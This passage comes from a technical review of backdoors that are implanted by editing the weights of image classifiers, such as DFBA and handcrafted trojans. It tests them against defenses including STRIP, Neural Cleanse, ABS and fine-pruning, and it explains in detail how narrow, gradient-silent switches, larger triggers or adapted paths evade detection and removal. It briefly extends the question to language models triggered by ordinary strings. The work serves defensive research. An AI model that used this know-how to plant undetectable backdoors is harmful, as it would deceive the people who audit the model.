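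In 2019, Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on five combinations of dataset and trigger, all with poisoned models, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs for each. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the triggered inputs for one trigger on handwritten digits and none in the other four settings. It also worked with a trigger that covered the whole image. For traffic signs, ten blended copies of each input were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 needed for the prediction.

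STRIP fails when the trigger works only on certain classes, such as airplanes but not trucks, because blending can change whether the model treats the image as an airplane. An attacker who knows the test can also train the model to evade it. Gao and colleagues tried this by giving blended triggered images random labels, but this raised the entropy of clean inputs above 3.0, which a defender could notice. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a subtler version that makes the entropy of triggered inputs match that of clean ones, and STRIP did not detect it. *SFIBA* (2025), a paper on invisible triggers, lists STRIP among the defenses that have difficulty detecting its attack.

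### Would blending close the switch?

STRIP can detect an implant only if the trigger still works after blending, and DFBA's switch works only if the trigger changes very little. The four-pixel switch, whose trigger is (1, 1, 0, 0), is an example.

Suppose a triggered image is averaged with a clean one whose corresponding pixels are (0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4). The result is (0.8, 0.75, 0.15, 0.2), and the switch's sum is

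0.8 + 0.75 − 0.15 − 0.2 − 1.9 = −0.7

so the switch closes. In general, if the clean image has weight b in the blend and distance D from the trigger, the blend has distance bD, and the switch stays open only if bD is less than 0.1. Here D is 1.6, so the clean image's weight would have to be below about 6%. With equal weights and uniformly random pixels, the chance that one copy opens the switch is

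0.2⁴ / 24 ≈ 0.00007

or about 0.7% for at least one copy in a hundred.

If the switch stays off for every blended copy, the model responds to the copies as it would without the trojan. The entropy of its predictions would be in the normal range, so STRIP would accept the input, and the model would assign the unblended image to the target class. The attacker wouldn't need to know about STRIP, because the narrow switch that keeps clean images from activating the path would also keep the blended copies from activating it.

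The answer changes if the defender adds the two images at full strength, capping values at 1, instead of averaging them. A clean image that is black in the trigger's area then leaves the trigger intact. Handwritten digits usually have black corners, so a trigger placed in a corner would survive in most copies, and STRIP should catch it. If the clean images had uniformly random pixels, the switch would stay open in only about 0.5% of copies.

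A handcrafted backdoor may be more vulnerable to averaging. For a neuron that reads pixels directly, averaging two images also averages the neuron's sums. If its average triggered sum is 5.2 standard deviations above the clean average, blending a triggered image with a clean one will typically give a sum about 2.6 standard deviations above it. The guard bias keeps the neuron silent for sums up to roughly one to three standard deviations above the clean average, so the neuron would often still fire, though more weakly. The later layers determine whether that is enough to keep the prediction on the target class.

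These arguments rest on the switch's arithmetic, not on experimental results. The nearest experiment is in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, where the attacker changes a model's weights with a patch. Before the attacker adapted the patch to STRIP, triggered inputs had entropies close to zero, which STRIP is designed to flag. However, the attacker made that patch by retraining, so the result is weak evidence about a switch set by hand. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) includes two attacks that flip bits in a model's stored weights, but its detector scans the parameters rather than screening inputs.

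### Covering part of the image

A defender can also disturb an image without fading the trigger. Gao and colleagues describe SentiNet, an earlier method that cuts out the region that most influences a prediction and pastes it onto other images. If the predictions for those images change, the region probably contains a trigger. This approach seems better suited to DFBA than averaging, because an exact copy of the trigger should still activate the backdoor. However, SentiNet must first find the right region, which is harder when the trigger is large.

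Cao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that run-time defenses could detect DFBA, and they tested one, PatchCleanser, on ImageNet. PatchCleanser covers different parts of an image with a patch and uses disagreements between the model's predictions to choose the final answer. When the patch hides the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive and the model can recognize the real object. With a patch that covered 1% of the image, PatchCleanser reduced DFBA's success rate for a small trigger to the level of random guessing.

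PatchCleanser fails against larger triggers. With a 31×31-pixel trigger, about 1.9% of the image, DFBA succeeded every time. In a convolutional network, the switch responds to only a small window of the image, so an uncovered part of a large trigger may be enough to open it. Cao and colleagues also defeated PatchCleanser with two 4×4 triggers in different places, since the patch could hide only one at a time. They did not need a second backdoor path because the same filter scans the whole image. No later study appears to have repeated these tests on DFBA.

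## Trigger inversion and the assumption that search can find the trigger

Activation clustering and STRIP both need triggered inputs, which a defender seldom has before an attack. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, using only some clean inputs, so the defender can run it before deployment. Because the method uses the finished model rather than its training data, it could in principle expose an implanted trojan as readily as a learned backdoor.

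*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which presents the best-known inversion method, describes a backdoor as a shortcut to the target class. A single pattern that makes a clean model classify every kind of traffic sign as a stop sign would have to cover much of the picture, but in a backdoored model the trigger alone is enough. The smallest pattern that sends all inputs to the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the smallest patterns for other classes. The paper's threat model includes backdoors that a third party adds after training, so the method is meant to cover implanted trojans.

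### One search per class

The defender treats each class in turn as a possible target. For a class t, the search looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimize

Σₓ ℓ(t, f((1 − m)x + mΔ)) + c|m|

The sum runs over clean images x, f is the model, and the loss ℓ is large when the model does not assign the altered image to class t. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, so the search can fade a pattern in gradually. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so a solid 4×4 square has size 16. The weight c (λ in the paper) determines how strongly the search favors small masks. During the search, the defender adjusts c so that the pattern still sends more than 99% of the clean images to class t.

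The search uses gradient descent to adjust the mask and the pattern instead of the model's weights. The defender repeats this for every class and checks whether any class's mask is abnormally small.

Suppose a ten-class model yields mask sizes of 12, 40, 44, 47, 50, 52, 55, 58, 61 and 66. The median is 51. The distances from this median range from 1 to 39, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 7. The anomaly index of a class is

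|mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. For the class with a mask of 12, the index is 39 / 10.4 ≈ 3.8. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, which here means any mask below about 30.

In 2019, Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They created four by poisoning, and the other two came from an earlier attack that designs a trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrains the model. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2.

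The search often recovered patterns smaller than the real triggers. For a 4×4 square on handwritten digits, the recovered mask had a size of 12 instead of 16. For one of the retrained face-recognition models, the mask had a size of 311 instead of 3,481, looked different from the real trigger and appeared elsewhere in the image. Wang and colleagues explain that retraining also affected other neurons, so a wider range of patterns could activate the backdoor. Neural Cleanse can therefore succeed without finding the attacker's trigger, as long as training has left one that is easier to find.

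A defender who takes a clean result as proof that there is no backdoor assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on almost every input, that the search can find it by following gradients, and that classes without a backdoor need much larger patterns.

### Larger or less reliable triggers

In 2021, Hong and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on handcrafted digit classifiers with checkerboard triggers, five times per model. When the trigger was larger than 12×12 pixels, the detection rate was at most 10%, and the attack still succeeded more than 98% of the time. With an 8×8 trigger, the detection rate fell to 0% after they lowered the attack success rate to 93%. To evade detection with a 4×4 trigger, they had to lower the success rate by 46%, which left the attack working only about half the time. All the models stayed above 94% accuracy.

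Both changes help the attacker. A larger trigger usually produces a larger recovered mask. In the ten-class example, a mask of 35 instead of 12 would have an index of only 1.5 and pass the test. A trigger that works on 93% of images misses the search's 99% target, so the search must enlarge the mask until the pattern works on more of the remaining images.

A defender could lower the target to, say, 90%. Wang and colleagues found that the exact target made little difference to detection, but the backdoors in their main experiments all worked at least 97% of the time. A lower target would shrink the masks of classes without a backdoor too.

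Poisoners can also choose larger or weaker triggers, and Wang and colleagues had already found the size limit with poisoned models. On handwritten digits, Neural Cleanse could detect triggers that covered up to 18% of the image, or about 141 of 784 pixels. Hong and colleagues' handcrafted models escaped detection with a 12×12 trigger, which covers 144 pixels, almost the same size at which poisoned models escaped. These results are due more to Neural Cleanse's narrow threat model than to weight editing.

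The largest trigger Neural Cleanse can detect depends on the task. For traffic signs, it failed when the trigger, a white square, was larger than 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the image. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it could still detect triggers that covered 39% of the image. According to Wang and colleagues, a clean class needs a larger pattern to attract every input when the model has more classes, so a large trigger still stands out.

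A poisoner can also weaken the outlier test by giving many classes their own triggers. In an experiment with 43 traffic-sign classes, the test became unreliable when more than 8 had one, because small masks were no longer unusual, although the search still recovered every trigger. A trigger that works only on inputs from certain classes is difficult for the standard search, which looks for one pattern that works on all inputs. Searching separately for each pair of source and target classes solved this in an experiment on digits, but with N classes it takes about N times as much computation unless the defender finds a shortcut.

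### A search with no gradient to follow

Cao and colleagues' DFBA evades Neural Cleanse even though its default trigger, a 4×4 square that works every time, is the kind Neural Cleanse is meant to find. They attribute this to the search receiving no useful gradient from the backdoor.

The four-pixel switch from earlier shows how this can happen. Its output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ − 1.9), and its trigger is (1, 1, 0, 0). When the sum inside the ReLU is positive, the gradient of the output is (1, 1, −1, −1), so a search that follows it brightens the first two pixels and darkens the others. When the sum is negative, the gradient is zero for all four pixels.

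Suppose the search has reached the pattern (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5). Two pixels are correct and the other two are halfway to their trigger values. The sum is 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1.9 = −0.9, so the gradient is still zero and doesn't indicate that the trigger is close. With a bias of −0.5 instead of −1.9, the sum would be 0.5. Following the gradient would then darken the last two pixels and lead the search to the trigger. A backdoor that responds to partial matches is therefore much easier to find.

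Cao and colleagues' Proposition 2 extends this point to defenses that rely only on the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input. If an input does not activate the backdoor path, this gradient is the same as in a model without the path, so the defense gives the same result for both models. For the path to stay inactive, as in Lemma 1, the input's weighted distance from the trigger must be at least λ, the switch's output on a triggered input.

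This proposition does not prove that Neural Cleanse can't find the trigger. The search adds a trial pattern to each image and computes the gradient on the modified image, not just on the clean one. If the trial pattern comes close enough to the trigger, the condition no longer holds, the switch opens, and the gradient points toward a better match. Applying the proposition to the whole search would require assuming that the search never gets close to the trigger, which is what we are trying to determine.

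Cao and colleagues say that the path stays inactive while Neural Cleanse is searching. As evidence, they cite their counts of the clean test images that activated it, which were almost all zero. But they report no such counts for the altered images that the search produced.

Trigger inversion starts by adding an arbitrary pattern to clean images. If none of the resulting images activates the backdoor path in the DFBA model, the search takes the same first step as it would on the model without that path. Given the same starting pattern and order of images, it continues exactly as it would on a clean model until a trial image happens to activate the path. Nothing before that point steers the search toward the trigger, so finding it depends on luck.

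For a 16-pixel trigger with weights of size 1 and λ = 0.1, the chance that a uniformly random pattern opens the switch is 0.1¹⁶ / 16!, or about 5 in 10³⁰. This understates the odds for a real search, because gradient descent may push many pixels to pure black or white, and DFBA's trigger consists entirely of those values. If each pixel were equally likely to end up black or white, the chance of a full match would be 1 in 65,536.

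The penalty on mask size makes a match even less likely. On a black background, the last two pixels of the four-pixel trigger already match, so the search only has to add the two white ones. Their mask values must sum to more than 1.9 before the switch opens. Until then, the switch does not push these values up, and the penalty pushes them down. The search could still raise them if white pixels in that position happened to increase the target class's score through the rest of the network.

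Only some implanted trojans expose this weakness in the search. In a handcrafted model, some clean inputs activate the altered neurons, so some gradient can pass through those neurons. Hong and colleagues also typically alter 3–10% of the neurons in a layer, which gives the search several routes to the target class.

### Results on handcrafted and data-free implants

In 2024, Cao and colleagues trained five clean digit classifiers, implanted DFBA in each, and ran Neural Cleanse with the full training set. It detected none of the five backdoored models. They compared this with a 100% detection rate for handcrafted models, which they took from a graph in Hong and colleagues' paper rather than measuring it themselves.

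The 100% figure applies to the default setting, with a small trigger at full strength. The much lower detection rates that Hong and colleagues emphasize are for triggers that the attacker had enlarged or weakened. Neural Cleanse can therefore find handcrafted backdoors if the attacker does nothing to evade it.

Five models are too few to establish how often DFBA evades Neural Cleanse. If Neural Cleanse had a 45% chance of detecting each one, it would still miss all five about 5% of the time. Cao and colleagues also reported no detections among five models on CIFAR-10, which makes a detection rate that high less plausible.

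Proposition 2 can't fully explain these failures, because Neural Cleanse also missed the two versions of DFBA whose path is active on clean inputs. It detected none of the five models with the version designed to evade pruning. The other version, on CIFAR-10, had an anomaly index of 1.138, below the detection threshold of 2.

An active path lets gradients through, so we would expect the search to do better on these versions. Cao and colleagues report only the verdicts and one anomaly index, not the recovered patterns, so we cannot tell whether the search failed to find the trigger or found a small pattern that the outlier test did not flag. These two failures would require different improvements.

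Cao and colleagues also tested I-BAU, a later backdoor-removal method. It repeatedly searches for a pattern that makes the model misclassify clean inputs when added to them, then retrains the model to classify inputs with that pattern correctly. On a convolutional digit classifier, I-BAU lowered accuracy from 99.01% to 93.05% and left DFBA's success rate at 100%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rate to 10%, but accuracy fell from 80.15% to 18.59%. Ten percent is chance level with ten classes, so this result reflects damage to the model more than a successful search for the trigger.

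Hong and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suggest that a search might miss a handcrafted backdoor because it creates a narrow dip in the loss, while poisoning creates a broad one that gradient descent finds easily. To support this, they measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which indicates how sharply the loss curves around the model's weights. On digit images with a square trigger, it averaged 0.77 for a poisoned model and 0.01 for a handcrafted one.

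The measurement only weakly supports their explanation. It measures what happens when the weights change, whereas a trigger search changes the input. A lower value also means gentler curvature, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp, narrow dip. On house numbers with the same kind of trigger, the handcrafted model's average was slightly higher, at 17.9 compared with 15.3, with a standard deviation of almost 50.

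Direct attempts to reconstruct triggers are more informative, and they show that results depend on the search method. Hong and colleagues tried Sun and Agarwal's method on simple handcrafted networks, altering 16 images separately and then cropping possible triggers from the results, but had little success recovering working triggers. Neural Cleanse instead optimizes a single pattern over a whole set of images, and Cao and colleagues report that it detected the handcrafted models in the default setting. When one method fails to reconstruct a trigger, another may still find it.

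### Small patterns in clean models

Even when the search works well, the defender can detect a backdoor only if clean classes need much larger patterns than the backdoored class does. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, found that this assumption, and the outlier test that relies on it, can fail with ordinary backdoors. All their backdoors came from training on poisoned data and used small, fixed triggers of the kind Neural Cleanse is meant to detect.

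The test cannot work with only two classes. Let the mask sizes be t₁ and t₂, with t₁ smaller. The median is halfway between them, so both lie (t₂ − t₁)/2 from it, and the MAD is also (t₂ − t₁)/2. The anomaly index is therefore 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67 whatever the two sizes are, and Neural Cleanse classifies every two-class model as clean.

The test can also fail with more classes. No mask can be smaller than zero, so the highest possible index for a small mask is the median divided by 1.4826 × MAD. If the MAD is more than about a third of the median, even a trigger with a mask of size zero would have an index below 2. In the ten-class example, where the median is 51, this would happen if the MAD were above about 17 instead of 7.

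The risk of false alarms grows with the number of classes. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the threshold by chance, or roughly 29 of 1,283. In Wang and colleagues' poisoned face-recognition model, which has 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 classes besides the real target. It flagged none in the clean version, so the bell curve is only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues argue that such false alarms are still useful because the flagged classes are easier to attack than others. But a defender still can't tell from them whether someone tampered with the model.

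Qiu and colleagues also tested four large networks, VGG19, ResNet101, Inceptionv4 and ResNeXt152, on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They trained a clean and a poisoned model for each pairing of network and dataset, and every backdoor had a success rate above 99%. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one of the eight pairings, VGG19 on CIFAR-10. It flagged the clean model along with the poisoned one in two others and missed the backdoor in the remaining five.

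As the networks became deeper, the recovered patterns looked less like the trigger and more like typical features of the target class. Clean models can have such features too, and the 2022 study of normally trained models mentioned earlier found working triggers that nobody had planted. So a search can end at a natural feature without reaching the backdoor, and a small mask may not indicate tampering.

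Very small triggers may still be rare in simple models that have no backdoor. Cao and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes a classifier predict a chosen class without a planted backdoor. Limited to 2×2 pixels, their best pattern succeeded 9.84% of the time, about chance for a ten-class task. DFBA succeeded every time with a trigger of that size. A defender who found a 2×2 pattern that always worked would therefore have good reason to suspect a backdoor, at least on a simple task like theirs.

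Language models raise further difficulties. Neural Cleanse compares classes, but a model that writes text or issues commands has no short list of possible outputs to compare. The attacker's trigger may be an ordinary string such as a server name, and a search can't adjust a word in small steps as it can a pixel. An inversion method for these models therefore needs a different way to search and a different test for suspicious results.

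### Stimulating neurons instead of inputs

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), another method from 2019, starts from the model's neurons. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the defender runs clean inputs through the model, holds most of a layer fixed and changes the activation of one neuron at a time. If raising a neuron's activation strongly increases the score of one class, the defender marks that neuron as suspicious. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, the defender then searches for an input pattern that activates it. In the released code, ABS reports a backdoor if such a pattern sends more than 88% of clean inputs to the class whose score the neuron raises.

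ABS assumes that one neuron, or a small group, controls the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues found that this often isn't true of poisoned models. When they poisoned 11% of the training examples, the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time, but ABS's best patterns were about as effective as those it found in clean models. The same happened at 1.5%. They suggest that heavy poisoning, such as 50%, concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it over many.

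They also poisoned half the training data but allowed each weight to differ from its value in a clean model by at most 0.01. This limit spread the backdoor over many neurons. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.84% of the time, but the best pattern ABS found worked on only 21.8% of inputs, compared with 21.2% for the clean model.

DFBA fits ABS's assumption much better than these poisoned models do, because its path has only one neuron per layer. The path stays inactive on clean inputs, but this would not protect it from the first stage of ABS, where the defender sets neuron activations directly. Raising the activation of a neuron on the path should increase the target class's score and lower all the others, which would make the neuron easy to flag as suspicious.

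The second stage could still fail, because the defender then has to find an input that activates the neuron. A search that follows the gradient of the neuron's output has the same problem as Neural Cleanse, since that gradient is zero for nearly all inputs. For the four-pixel switch, the search could instead maximize the sum before the ReLU, whose gradient is (1, 1, −1, −1) everywhere, even when the switch is closed. This would lead straight to (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the trigger. For later neurons on the path, the sum before the ReLU depends on the switch's output, so it stays flat until the switch opens. Whether ABS could recover DFBA's trigger would therefore depend on which layer the defender examines and whether the search uses a neuron's value before or after the ReLU. Qiu and colleagues tested only trained backdoors, so their results do not show whether ABS could recover this trigger.

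## Fine-pruning, fine-tuning and the assumption that clean data exposes the backdoor

A defender who can't find a trigger can still try to repair the model. Pruning deletes neurons, and fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target class or even whether the model has a backdoor, so anyone who downloads a model can apply both as a precaution. In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg combined the two in a method called fine-pruning, which researchers still test against new attacks.

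### Prune first, then train

The defender runs clean inputs through the model and records the average activation of each neuron or filter in a late layer. They delete these one at a time, starting with the least active, measure accuracy after each deletion, and stop once it has fallen by a preset amount. Then they train the remaining network on clean data, partly to recover the lost accuracy.

Suppose a layer has eight filters with average activations of 0, 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2, and the model's accuracy is 92%. Deleting the first four lowers accuracy to 91%, and deleting the fifth as well lowers it to 86%. A defender who accepts a loss of up to five points therefore deletes only the first four and then starts training.

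The pruning step relies on backdoor neurons being dormant on clean inputs, so that they come early in this ranking. The training step relies on clean data to overwrite whatever part of the backdoor the pruning missed. An implant can satisfy one assumption and violate the other. DFBA's path outputs exactly zero on almost all clean inputs, which satisfies the pruning assumption but also keeps further training on clean data from overwriting the path.

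### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Clean data contains no triggered inputs, so the loss doesn't penalize the model's answers to them. Fine-tuning on clean data can remove a backdoor only as a side effect of other weight changes, and the loss produces little change when the model already classifies that data well. With the standard loss for classifiers, the gradient with respect to each class's score is the class's predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, none of these gradients exceeds 0.001 in magnitude.

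For a silent neuron, the gradients are exactly zero. Let the neuron have inputs aᵢ, incoming weights wᵢ, a sum z, an output h = ReLU(z) and one outgoing weight v, and let g be the gradient of the loss L at the point that the neuron feeds into. Then

∂L/∂wᵢ = g · v · ReLU′(z) · aᵢ

∂L/∂v = g · h

ReLU′(z), the slope of the ReLU, is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z is negative, both ReLU′(z) and h are zero, so neither weight changes, however large g is. The four-pixel switch from earlier has a sum of −1.5 on the clean input (0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4), so its weights stay at 1, 1, −1 and −1 no matter how often training uses that image.

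Cao and colleagues state this for the whole path in their Proposition 3. If no example in the fine-tuning set activates the backdoor path, fine-tuning doesn't change the parameters of its neurons. Their proof also relies on these neurons taking no input from the rest of the network. Even changing every other weight in the model can't reactivate the path or shut it off.

The proposition covers only changes that come from the gradient. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step regardless of the gradient. If it shrank the toy switch's weights by 5% and left the bias at −1.9, the sum on the trigger would be 0.95 + 0.95 − 1.9 = 0, and the switch would never open again. If it shrank the bias too, the switch's output on the trigger would only fall from 0.1 to 0.095. A narrow switch may therefore be more fragile than the proposition suggests when weight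 decay applies to the weights but not the bias.

### The guard bias and five epochs of fine-tuning

The guard bias in Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoor relies on the same effect. They need this bias only near the output, because a neuron that outputs zero there also blocks the gradient from passing through it to earlier layers.

This protection is weaker than DFBA's because some clean inputs still activate the guarded neurons. Altered neurons in earlier layers may also feed ordinary neurons, which can pass gradients back to them. We therefore expect fine-tuning to weaken a handcrafted backdoor slowly but leave a completely silent path unchanged.

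To test the guard bias, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned and handcrafted models on clean images for five epochs, or passes through the data. Afterward, the handcrafted backdoor had a higher success rate than the poisoned one in nine of twelve combinations of network, dataset and trigger, the same rate in two and a lower rate in one. Success rates were 88% to 100% for the handcrafted models and 82% to 100% for the poisoned ones. The handcrafted models' largest advantage was six percentage points.

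Five epochs of fine-tuning would thus have failed against either kind of backdoor. In some cases fine-tuning even helped the attacker by restoring accuracy that a handcrafted model had lost, and Hong and colleagues point out that an attacker could fine-tune the model before delivering it. They also concede that fine-tuning always removes the backdoor if it continues long enough, since it then amounts to training from scratch. That is plausible for their own backdoor, but under the conditions of Proposition 3, more epochs would not help against DFBA.

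Earlier results for poisoned models were more encouraging. In 2020, Truong and colleagues kept 19% of their data clean and used it to retrain models they had poisoned with the rest. A few epochs of retraining greatly reduced the attack success rate without hurting accuracy, although one architecture, NasNet, still misclassified almost 20% of images with a square trigger.

The backdoors in that study started out weaker. Truong and colleagues poisoned about 2% of their flower-photograph training set and considered success rates above 60% alarming. Hong and colleagues poisoned 5–20% of their training data and started from success rates of 93% or more. Heavier poisoning may create a backdoor that takes longer to overwrite, though the two studies also differ in their networks and triggers.

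In 2024, Cao and colleagues compared the two implants by fine-tuning handwritten-digit classifiers on the entire MNIST training set, which is more clean data than most defenders have. The handcrafted backdoor's success rate fell as the number of epochs increased, while DFBA's stayed high. Both results are expected from the gradient argument.

On CIFAR-10, the reported success rates after fine-tuning were 100% for DFBA and 88% for the handcrafted attack. After fine-pruning, the rates were 100% and 84%. The two handcrafted figures match those Hong and colleagues had published for a checkerboard trigger, so they may not be new measurements.

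### The quietest neurons go first

A ReLU can't output less than zero, so a neuron that outputs zero on all clean inputs has the lowest possible average activation, and fine-pruning deletes it before any neuron that fires on them. By the reasoning behind Theorem 1, deleting it doesn't reduce accuracy on the defender's data. DFBA's backdoor uses one neuron per layer, so pruning any one of them disables it.

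Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a defender can prune such neurons. They test a version adapted to the defense, but don't report how fine-pruning affects the silent version.

To survive pruning, an implant's neurons must respond to clean inputs at least as strongly as some neurons the model needs to stay accurate. But unlike a silent path, the implant's path then contributes to the target class's score on clean inputs, which could cause mistakes. Clean training also produces a gradient that can change the path's weights, and Proposition 3 no longer applies.

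The attacker can still find a compromise, because the path can respond much more strongly to the trigger than to clean inputs. Suppose the correct class leads the target class by 5 points on a clean image. A path neuron has an activation of 1 on clean inputs and 100 on triggered ones, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 points to the target class. The neuron then adds 0.5 points on the clean image, too little to change the prediction, and 50 on the triggered one. Fine-pruning ranks the neuron only by its clean activation of 1, which may be ordinary. Fine-tuning does receive a gradient, but there is little pressure to remove the extra 0.5 points because they cause no mistake.

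### How the handcrafted backdoor handles pruning

Fine-pruning ranks convolutional filters, so Hong and colleagues avoid filters with low activations on clean inputs. While building the implant, they also run the pruning themselves and choose other filters if it removes any of theirs. The guard bias keeps neurons silent on clean inputs in the fully connected layers that follow, which their fine-pruning test doesn't prune. A defender who also ranked neurons in those layers might do better.

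They then pruned poisoned and handcrafted models until accuracy had fallen by 5%. The table gives the attack success rates that remained.

| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned model | Handcrafted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Checkerboard | 69% | 96% |
| SVHN | Random pattern | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pattern | 96% | 82% |
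| CIFAR-10 | Watermark | 98% | 81% |

Pruning weakened the handcrafted backdoor less than the poisoned one on SVHN, but more on CIFAR-10. With the checkerboard trigger, the handcrafted backdoor's success rate fell by 4 points on SVHN (from 100%) and by 13 on CIFAR-10 (from 97%). The poisoned backdoor's success rate fell by 27 points on SVHN and 5 on CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues also adjusted the trigger to the network for CIFAR-10. With one network type and two datasets, we can't tell whether the dataset or the trigger adjustment caused the reversal.

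In these 2022 results, fine-pruning did poorly against both handcrafted and poisoned backdoors. Even in its best case, the poisoned SVHN model with a checkerboard trigger, the backdoor still worked on more than two-thirds of images. The results don't support a general claim that handcrafted backdoors resist pruning better than poisoned ones.

Hong and colleagues also prepared the implant, but not the poisoned models, for this test. They chose filters that would survive pruning up to a certain loss of accuracy, but the defender later accepted a larger loss of 5%, which may be why the implant lost some of its effect.

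### How DFBA handles pruning

The adapted version of DFBA relies on its path responding far more strongly to the trigger than to clean inputs. Cao and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits in 2024. Its success rate stayed high whatever fraction of neurons they pruned, while the handcrafted backdoor's fell as they pruned more. The adapted version's success rate also stayed high when they pruned neurons, allowing up to a 5% loss of accuracy, and then trained the model on the full training set.

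The adapted version also kept a 100% success rate after 50 epochs of fine-tuning, even though Proposition 3 doesn't protect it. The toy calculation above suggests this is because a path that causes no mistakes on clean data gives training little to correct. But a classifier makes few mistakes on handwritten digits anyway, because the task is easy, so the gradients would be small throughout. A harder dataset would be a better test.

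Cao and colleagues also considered a simpler defense, deleting first-layer neurons that never fire on clean data. Another variant of DFBA, whose first filter is active on clean images, evaded this defense on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and fine-pruning also failed against that variant. This result doesn't depend on MNIST, but it again comes from the people who designed the attack and knew the defense.

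A second kind of pruning ignores activations. Lipschitz pruning calculates a bound for each filter, from its weights alone, on how much its output can change when its input changes by a given amount. It then compares the filters within a layer and removes those whose bound exceeds

μ + uσ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the bounds in that layer and u is a threshold the defender sets. The method needs no data, so a neuron can't escape by behaving in a certain way on clean inputs. It suits DFBA because the path has to amplify a faint signal from the switch until it overrides everything else.

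Cao and colleagues adapted DFBA to this defense as well by moving most of the amplification to the output layer, which Lipschitz pruning does not prune. The attack's success rate stayed high for every value of u they tried on MNIST. With a small u, the defense removed so many ordinary neurons that clean accuracy fell, but the backdoor still worked.

I-BAU failed to remove the DFBA backdoor from either a convolutional digit classifier or a simpler, fully connected network. It lowered the convolutional classifier's accuracy by about six percentage points. On the fully connected network, accuracy barely changed, from 95.51% to 95.58%, and the attack's success rate stayed at 100%.

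### An independent test of nine removal methods

Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested DFBA in 2025 alongside eleven attacks that create a backdoor through training. They applied nine removal methods to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and counted a backdoor as surviving if its success rate stayed above 60%. Unless they specified otherwise, they used each attack's default settings, which for DFBA presumably means the silent version.

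| Removal method | How it works | DFBA's remaining success rate | Surviving trained attacks (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, then trains | 0.03% | 7 |
| ANP | Adds noise to the weights to find backdoor neurons, then removes them | 9.55% | 1 |
| Lipschitz pruning | Removes filters that could amplify a signal unusually strongly | 9.57% | 2 |
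| RNP | Makes the model unlearn and relearn clean data, then removes the neurons this exposes | 0.90% | 1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Trains on clean data | 10.10% | 5 |
| FT-SAM | Trains in a way that reduces unusually large weights | 5.24% | 0 |
| FST | Trains the model to use different internal features than before | 57.62% | 2 |
| I-BAU | Searches for a harmful pattern, then trains against it | 100% | 1 |
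| BTI-DBF(U) | Reconstructs a trigger, then trains against it | 100% | 3 |

Fine-pruning was the least effective pruning method against trained backdoors, but it almost completely removed DFBA, which is implanted by editing weights. DFBA was easier to remove this way than most backdoors made by poisoning, the reverse of what the original DFBA experiments suggest. In those experiments, Cao and colleagues tested versions of DFBA that they had adapted to withstand pruning, so the pruning results don't contradict each other.

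An attack success rate near either 0% or 10% after a defense can mean that the backdoor no longer works. A clean ten-class model puts about a tenth of all images in the target class, so the difference may only reflect whether the test includes images that already belong to that class.

DFBA's model had an accuracy of 88.99% before any defense and 88.96% after each of ANP, Lipschitz pruning and RNP, a difference of three images in 10,000. This small drop suggests that the methods deleted little more than the silent path, although Xu and colleagues don't list the neurons that each method removed.

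The two methods that left DFBA fully intact both begin by looking for a trigger, so they fail in the same way as trigger inversion. I-BAU's result also supports the view that its apparent success on CIFAR-10 in the 2024 test by Cao and colleagues came from damaging the model. Here the model stayed usable, with 85.48% accuracy, and the backdoor worked every time.

Cao and colleagues tested the adapted versions of DFBA against fine-pruning, fine-tuning, Lipschitz pruning and I-BAU, but not against ANP, RNP or FT-SAM. An implant that responds to clean inputs avoids the ranking used in fine-pruning, but ANP instead looks for neurons that can set off the backdoor when their weights change slightly.

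### Why did plain fine-tuning work?

Plain fine-tuning lowered DFBA's success rate to 10.10% in the study by Xu and colleagues, even though Proposition 3 implies that fine-tuning shouldn't change the backdoor path. The proposition is correct, so probably either one of its conditions didn't hold or the training program changed the path in some other way. Possible causes include weight decay and batch normalization, which ResNet-18 uses but the digit classifiers that Cao and colleagues tested did not.

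During training, batch normalization shifts and scales the values in each channel to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the current batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. When the finished model is in use, batch normalization relies on a stored average and standard deviation instead. The same neuron can therefore respond differently to the same image in training and in use.

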